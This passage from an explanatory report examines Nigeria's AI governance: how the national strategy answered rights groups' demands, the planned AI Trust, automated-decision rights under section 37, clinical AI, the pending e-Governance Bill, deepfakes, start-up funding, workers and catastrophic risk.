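| DSN | 9 |
| UNESCO | 4 |
| Luminate | 2 |
| Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB), a Lagos innovation centre | 2 |
| CJID | 1 |

Technology companies, some of which sell the systems that the strategy is meant to govern, were far better represented on the list than rights groups. Huawei alone had seven entries, while Paradigm Initiative and the organisations that endorsed its 2022 brief had none. Effoduh is listed, but under a Canadian law school. The list may not include everyone who commented during the public consultation, so Paradigm Initiative could still have taken part.

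### Five demands compared

Three accounts describe the final text in some detail: the OECD entry, Buza and Taha's report, and the legal review in Izuogu's *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026). In the table, "absent" means that none of the three mentions the measure and the draft's chapters on ethics and governance do not contain it.

| Demand | What the briefs asked for | What the strategy offers | Result |
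|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A human rights assessment of every AI system before adoption | A national framework for assessing ethics | Weakened |
| Independent oversight | An independent data ombudsman (2021); human and public oversight of AI (2022) | An independent AI regulator and an ethics expert group | Adopted on paper |
| Remedy | Channels and staff to handle complaints from people harmed | No complaints route | Absent |
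| Limits on security uses | Limits on AI in policing, justice, immigration and national security, or a justification for it | No such limits | Absent |
| Civil-society participation | Consultation on the strategy and a part in governing AI | Some groups consulted; places planned in the ethics group | Weakened |

On oversight, the strategy arguably goes further than the briefs. The ministry's draft described a regulator that would check compliance with ethical standards, review how organisations use AI and mediate disputes. But a regulator with real powers would need a law, and the bills that could create such a regulator are still before the National Assembly. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, describe the ethics group as something the government "aims to establish". Neither body was operating nearly a year after publication.

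The change from human rights to ethics in the assessments matters because Nigerians can already go to court over a breach of their constitutional rights, whereas the ministry had yet to settle the ethical principles when it wrote the draft. It suggested some, including non-discrimination, transparency, responsible data governance, "technical robustness and safety" and decoloniality. These overlap with El-Usman's seven but leave out proportionality and human oversight, the two that would do most to restrain an official who wanted to rely on an AI system's output.

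Binding rules have come from elsewhere. A data protection directive that took effect in September 2025 requires impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data, including automated decisions. Since February 2025, federal bodies have also needed NITDA's approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more. This approval rule is the closest the government has come to meeting Effoduh's demand on procurement, but it is useful only if the officials involved can judge what they are buying. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* argues that contracts and clearance cannot replace public employees who know how to test a system.

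The clearest loss was in provisions for redress. The draft gave the regulator power to mediate disputes, which might have grown into a complaints service. Yet after reviewing the final text, Izuogu still recommended that the strategy build in human review and appeals, and that organisations explain automated decisions in areas such as credit, recruitment, health care and law enforcement. Izuogu found that the strategy endorses the principles of the Data Protection Act without specifying what they require of people who build and use AI. The criticism carries some weight because Izuogu is one of the strategy's listed contributors and otherwise praises it.

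The ministry's draft includes the risk of bias in algorithms "used for security purposes" in a table of national weaknesses, but proposes no restriction in response. Its examples of legal reform are retraining for workers, unemployment benefits and affordable internet access.

The draft's treatment of risk helps to explain the pattern. Its chart lists 25 AI risks, from job losses and cyberattacks to "existential risks", but its table of planned responses covers only six, all of them risks to the strategy's own success, such as a shortage of money or skilled staff. "Ethical concerns" is the only one rated extreme, and the ministry defined it as public distrust of AI over problems like bias and privacy violations. The table therefore treats these problems as a risk to the adoption of AI, while the Paradigm Initiative briefs focus on the risk to the people whose rights a system violates. A government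 that sees the problem as the table does has good reason to publish ethical principles and run awareness campaigns, and less reason to pay for a complaints office.

### Did the briefs influence the strategy?

There is little evidence that rights groups' demands influenced the national strategy. The strongest is that Effoduh, who wrote the first brief, is on the list of contributors and so had some part in the process. The list does not record what any contributor proposed or whether the ministry accepted it. Effoduh's most distinctive demand, for limits on security uses, is not in the strategy.

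Neither brief seems to be among the strategy's 73 references. For its discussion of AI risk, the ministry relied on three consultancies (PwC, KPMG and McKinsey), the World Economic Forum, and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

El-Usman took the seven principles from UNESCO's recommendation, and the final strategy also refers to it, so the strategy would probably have called for fairness, transparency and ethical assessment without El-Usman's influence. Effoduh asked for a full data protection law and an independent commission, and Nigeria got both in 2023, but a bill to create them was already before the National Assembly when Effoduh wrote.

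Paradigm Initiative's briefs may have helped in ways that the strategy's text doesn't show, for instance by making officials familiar with the idea of assessing AI before using it. Showing this would require minutes from the working groups, an official reply to the comments, or an account from someone who took part.

### The National AI Trust

The government also plans to guide AI through a National AI Trust. The Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved it by 4 February 2025, when the ministry announced the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*. The trust would include ten AI experts and the ministers for communications and for science, and it would raise money, provide oversight and steer investment in AI. Those tasks could conflict, since a body that has to attract investors may be slow to criticise what they build.

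The Trust's planners were still working out the basics in August 2026, although Buza and Taha describe it as established. At meetings in London in June, Lagos in July and Abuja in August, they discussed what the Trust should achieve, how to make it legally durable, where its independent funding would come from and how to choose its members fairly. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* describes it as an independent body "being established under a presidential directive".

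It is hard to tell how independent the Trust will be. Warwick Business School, which hosted the London meeting, reported that the Trust will be separate from the government, but the membership announced in 2025 included two serving ministers. A later president could also withdraw a directive more easily than repeal a law. In FMCIDE's *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*, Tijani responded to that worry by saying the Trust will outlast the present government if it can show its value. CcHUB, which Tijani co-founded and ran before becoming minister, is leading the research and design with support from the MacArthur Foundation. It knows the field well, but it is not an obvious choice to design a check on the minister.

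Civil society has no reserved seat in the membership announced so far, but it has taken part in the planning. Civil-society representatives attended the London meeting alongside executives from companies such as Microsoft and Goldman Sachs, Canice reported in *Minister Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision*. CJID's Olorunyomi spoke at the Nigerian meetings. One of the ten expert places could go to someone from a rights group, and these groups had a chance to ask for one because the selection rules were still under discussion in August.

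## What are Nigerians arguing about now: harms, regulation and safety?

Nigerians already have a legal right to challenge some decisions that software makes about them, but the regulator responsible for that right suspects that lenders often ignore it. Much of the current argument is about whether the country also needs a law specifically on AI, and who should enforce it. Other disputes concern clinical tools, deepfakes, money for start-ups and working conditions. Catastrophic risk from very capable AI gets some attention, but much less. Lawyers, analysts, officials and campaigners lead this debate, and their priorities are poor evidence of what most Nigerians think about AI.

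### A trader, a loan and section 37

Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing of their personal data, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
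- A written law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
- The person has consented.

*Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (Adetokunbo Abiola, African Arguments, 2026) describes how a phone app's scoring model could deny a market trader a small loan. The model would treat a cheap phone and frequent changes of SIM card as signs of risk because it was trained mostly on data from salaried Android users in Lagos. Abiola names no lender and cites no study for this, so the example is plausible but not a documented case.

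To use section 37, the trader would have to show that no person took part in the decision. The section does not specify how much human involvement would rule out a claim, so a lender might argue that having an employee approve the model's results in bulk is enough. She would also have to show that the refusal affected her significantly, which should be easier if she needed the money to buy stock. Even then, the lender could say that it needed the score to decide whether to enter into a contract, or that she consented when she accepted the app's terms.

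Even when an exception applies, the lender must provide safeguards, including the trader's rights to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. For most borrowers, section 37 therefore works more as a right to have a decision reviewed than as a ban on automated lending. She could show a reviewer sales records that were not in the model's data, though the reviewer might still refuse her.

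But she first has to know that software made the decision. Section 34 lets people ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them and what the likely consequences are, but it does not expressly give them a right to the reasons for a particular refusal. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which may investigate and order the lender to comply or to stop using her data.

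Abiola argues that poor enforcement makes the right impossible to use in court. That seems too strong, given the powers the Act gives the Commission. But the Commission's own 2024 annual report, quoted in African Arguments, described the lack of human involvement in automated decisions as "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission also had "a strong suspicion" that companies had refused people benefits without telling them the real reason.

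The Commission's report for 2025 (NDPC, 2026) repeats both remarks and says that people hardly know such decisions exist. Either the problem continued or the Commission reused its old text. Neither remark is a measurement, because the Commission does not name any lenders or count refusals.

The Commission seems to have enough ways to find out more. Financial firms filed 897 of the 2,224 compliance audits that it broke down by sector, so it already hears regularly from many of the companies it suspects. But its investigations across all subjects fell from 213 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. It describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive", which makes sense for companies that are new to the law but less sense for a practice it has called notorious two years in a row.

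People who contest an automated decision also need a quick answer. Abiola describes Angela Olusola, a 46-year-old mother of three whose account was frozen after a fraud-detection system flagged her transactions. For two to three days, she could not buy food, pay for transport or restock her business. A right to contest the decision would have helped her only if the bank had answered within hours.

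### AI in clinics

The two recent tests of clinical AI in Nigeria used artificial cases, so they can show how a tool fails but not how many patients it has harmed. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) used 20 written cases to check whether a change of language affected a model's performance. It calls on developers to publish the conditions in which their models fail, test those models in the Nigerian Pidgin that patients speak as well as in standard English, and report accuracy separately for different groups. No Nigerian framework requires such tests before a clinic starts using a tool.

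In *NAFDAC Regulation of AI-Powered Medical Devices in Nigeria*, Ahanwa points out that hospitals, clinics and telemedicine services already use AI devices, but the medicines regulator, NAFDAC, has no framework designed for them. The paper calls this a "regulatory vacuum", which is a slight exaggeration, since NAFDAC has had medical-device regulations since 2024 and has drafted new ones.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how well language models sort primary care patients by urgency, also found systematic failures. It nevertheless warns against treating them as a reason to keep AI out of clinics, because the alternative is often a community health worker with limited training and no decision support. A flawed model may do much better. This is a fair point, but settling it would require comparing health workers' results with and without the tool on real patients.

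### Does Nigeria need an AI law now?

Critics say the government is adopting AI faster than it is regulating it. In *Ambition without architecture*, an opinion article in Premium Times, Ochube (2026) predicted "immeasurable and escalating harm" unless Nigeria passes binding AI legislation. Glory Chidera Madueke, writing in African Arguments, describes GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that the government launched in May 2026 to help people use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The company Publica AI built it with the communications ministry, NCAIR and Meta.

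NITDA also has a roadmap for using AI in its own work. The agency is considering software that would process documents and write first drafts of regulations. It is also considering "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to coordinate work between departments. Madueke worries that one fault could affect a great many people, since Nigeria has issued over 100 million national identity numbers and its social safety-net programme supports over eight million households.

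GovGuide explains how to apply for a document but does not decide who gets one, so section 37 would rarely apply. Wrong answers are a more likely problem. The leading models did badly on Afolabi and colleagues' questions about Nigerian statistics. An assistant that looks up official documents could do much better, but the result is still a good reason to test GovGuide in all four languages on the questions people ask. The risks would be far greater if the government used AI to choose which households receive support.

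For such decisions, Madueke wants human review to involve more than an official watching the process. The agency should be able to see the information behind a decision and trace the cause of an error, even when an outside company built the model. Suppliers should not change their terms or data requirements without a new evaluation. The government may struggle to do this. Abiola cites NITDA's own estimate that over 56% of government IT projects fail to meet expectations because of faults in procurement, design or implementation.

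Business lawyers put more weight on leaving companies room to grow. At a Lagos summit in July 2026, Oluseyi Adisa of T&A Legal, the law firm that hosted it, said that Nigeria's rules "must not be imported wholesale from another jurisdiction", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: Stakeholders Push for Collaborative Ai Governance* (2026). Adisa was arguing about how to design the rules, which should protect citizens while "enabling businesses to innovate and thrive".

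Small firms have reason to worry about early AI rules. Meta can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of users, while a Lagos start-up may have to pay for them before it has any customers. Data protection is a possible precedent. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's revenue from compliance rose from ₦94.4 million in 2022 to ₦4.99 billion in 2025, by its own figures, while its yearly investigations rose only from 117 to 146. Some of that money may be penalties on large companies, but a founder could still reasonably fear that an AI regulator would be better at collecting money than at catching offenders.

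### The e-Governance Bill

The National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill is the closest Nigeria has come to a binding law on AI. Much of it concerns other things, such as giving electronic contracts and signatures the same legal force as paper ones. Adaramola writes in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* that the bill would require developers and users of AI systems in business and government to make them fair, transparent, secure, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight. Their duties would increase with a system's potential impact.

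NITDA would be the main regulator, with powers to:

- audit companies and accredit other AI auditors
- order corrections and suspend systems that it considers an imminent risk
- impose fines of up to ₦10 million (about $7,300) or up to 2% of a company's gross annual revenue in Nigeria
- let companies try out new products under supervision, in what regulators call a "sandbox"

The main gain for the trader could be that a lender would have to guard against discrimination in its scoring model before anyone complained. Under Section 37, each borrower has to discover the problem and object.

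Accounts differ on whether the bill sorts systems by risk. Adaramola found no risk categories in it, only a list of things for NITDA to consider when it writes regulations, including how severe the damage might be and whether anyone could reverse it. But Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's committee on ICT and cybersecurity, told the Lagos summit that the bill has "about four or five" categories with different requirements. Salisu also said lawmakers had amended it in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the two may have been describing different versions. Small firms could plan more easily if the law itself specified which category they were in.

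The choice of NITDA as regulator deserves more debate than it seems to have had. The agency both promotes and regulates the technology industry, and its own centre, NCAIR, helped to build GovGuide. Under the bill, NITDA could have to judge a system its own staff had worked on. The National AI Strategy promised an independent regulator instead, and a separate 2025 bill would set up a National AI Commission. But NITDA already reviews government IT projects, while a new commission would need money and scarce technical staff before it could do anything.

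Civil society's view of the bill is unclear. Adaramola works at Tech Hive Advisory, one of the groups that endorsed Paradigm Initiative's 2022 brief, but Adaramola's article mostly advises companies on how to prepare, such as by documenting their risk assessments and making clear who is accountable for AI decisions. Civil-society organisations joined the call at the Lagos summit for a "collaborative approach" that protects citizens' rights, but this is too general to show what they think of particular clauses.

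Adaramola is more critical of the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, also from 2025. It would make foreign companies that train AI on Nigerian data pay 2% of their annual Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund. They would have to store Nigerian users' data in the country and do at least 30% of their AI research using Nigerian data there. They would also need NITDA's approval to send data abroad. Adaramola warns that this could conflict with the Data Protection Act, which allows many transfers without prior permission.

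The levy and special licences both respond to the complaint that foreign companies profit from Nigerians' speech and writing. The levy is the blunter measure and would raise money for AI in Nigeria without requiring anyone to negotiate over each dataset, but it would be no easier to enforce.

In July 2026 Salisu said that the e-Governance Bill was at its third reading and would become law "in the next few weeks", according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). At the end of October Abiola was still writing of a regulatory void, and the bill appears not to have become law by early December. Earlier Nigerian AI bills were also delayed. A 2021 bill for an AI and robotics agency lapsed, and in December 2024 lawmakers combined several earlier proposals for a second reading. The present National Assembly's term ends in 2027, so the e-Governance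 Bill could lapse too.

### Deepfakes and the 2027 election

In 2025, scammers added a cloned voice to a genuine video of Martins Vincent Otse, a popular social media personality, and promoted it on Facebook. The fake Otse offered viewers up to $1,000 a month for joining an online chat scheme designed to get their savings and personal information. Fraud is a crime with or without AI, so an AI law would probably do little to deter scammers, but rules for the platforms that carry such videos might do more.

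False political audio is harder to deal with. Before the 2023 presidential election, a clip spread online in which Atiku Abubakar, a former vice-president and one of the main candidates, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with party colleagues. Fact-checkers judged it false and AI-generated. Investigations followed, but nobody was prosecuted. Abiola blames a gap in the law, which covers defamation but does not assign responsibility when someone uses a generative model to produce a lie. It may also have been hard to find out who made the clip, and even a successful prosecution would have come long after the vote.

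With the next general election due in early 2027, quick and credible corrections will probably matter more than new offences. CJID's fact-checking tools could help, but AI checks facts less accurately in African languages than in English, so newsrooms will still need people who can listen to a suspicious clip in its audience's language. The Data Protection Commission (NDPC) also warns, in its list of privacy violations, that companies' profiling of people's behaviour could lead to large-scale political manipulation.

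### Start-up money and workers' rights

In September 2024, the government and Google launched a ₦100 million fund (about $61,000) for ten start-ups, which caused an argument about how serious the country was about AI. If the start-ups shared the money equally, each would get ₦10 million. Critics pointed out that other Google programmes had given single start-ups up to $350,000, as Techpoint Africa's *$1.5M AI fund* (2024) reported.

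Tijani, the minister, replied in a television interview by citing Luminate's grant to the Nigeria AI Collective's managers, but that money was not for start-ups. His better argument in the interview was that the government was also working on basic infrastructure, including 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable (summarised in Aimuengheuwa, 2024, *‘We’re Pooling Resources’*). AI companies would benefit from that, but only after several years and once the government had found the $2 billion it needed.

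Workers have made more definite progress. Tokede (2026) reports in *Nigeria: Luminate - Nigeria Shows Global Tech Giants Not Beyond Reach* that app-based drivers won government recognition for what Luminate's chief executive, Melanie Hui, called Africa's first e-hailing trade union. Ride-hailing apps typically use software to assign trips and set fares, so a union lets drivers bargain over automated decisions as a group. Under section 37, each driver would have to challenge a decision alone, and the company could reply that the driver's contract made the decision necessary.

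A drivers' union does not help the people who record speech or label data for AI developers. They may find it harder to organise than drivers do, because many do short tasks at home for small payments and never meet one another. Their interests also differ from the drivers', since they may care about how their recordings are used later as well as about pay.

### Catastrophic risk

Some people worry that very capable AI could escape human control or help someone cause mass deaths. Nigeria officially recognised this kind of danger in November 2023, when it joined other countries at Britain's AI safety summit in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. The ministry's draft strategy also listed "existential risks" but included no plan for addressing them.

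A local group, AI Safety Nigeria, also runs a fellowship and reading groups. The public record is thin, but that does not show that Nigerian researchers are indifferent. Some may work on the problem abroad or in international teams, and people who write about loans and deepfakes may also worry about larger dangers.

Nigerian advocates have a practical reason to concentrate on loans, clinics and scams. Nigerian regulators can inspect a lender in Lagos, whereas the companies building the most capable models are in the United States and China. But an AI disaster that began abroad could reach Nigeria, and Nigerians would have had little say in preventing it. Nigeria's influence would have to come mainly through international agreements, its large market and technical work that others neglect, such as testing whether models' safeguards work in Hausa or Igbo.

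The e-Governance Bill could help somewhat here too. According to Adaramola, NITDA would have to consider, among other things, how autonomous a system is and whether people can intervene. NITDA could also suspend a system that posed an imminent risk, although that would stop only its use in Nigeria, not its development elsewhere. The agency may need such rules for itself first. If it lets AI agents coordinate work between departments, its staff will have to be able to see what the agents are doing and stop them.
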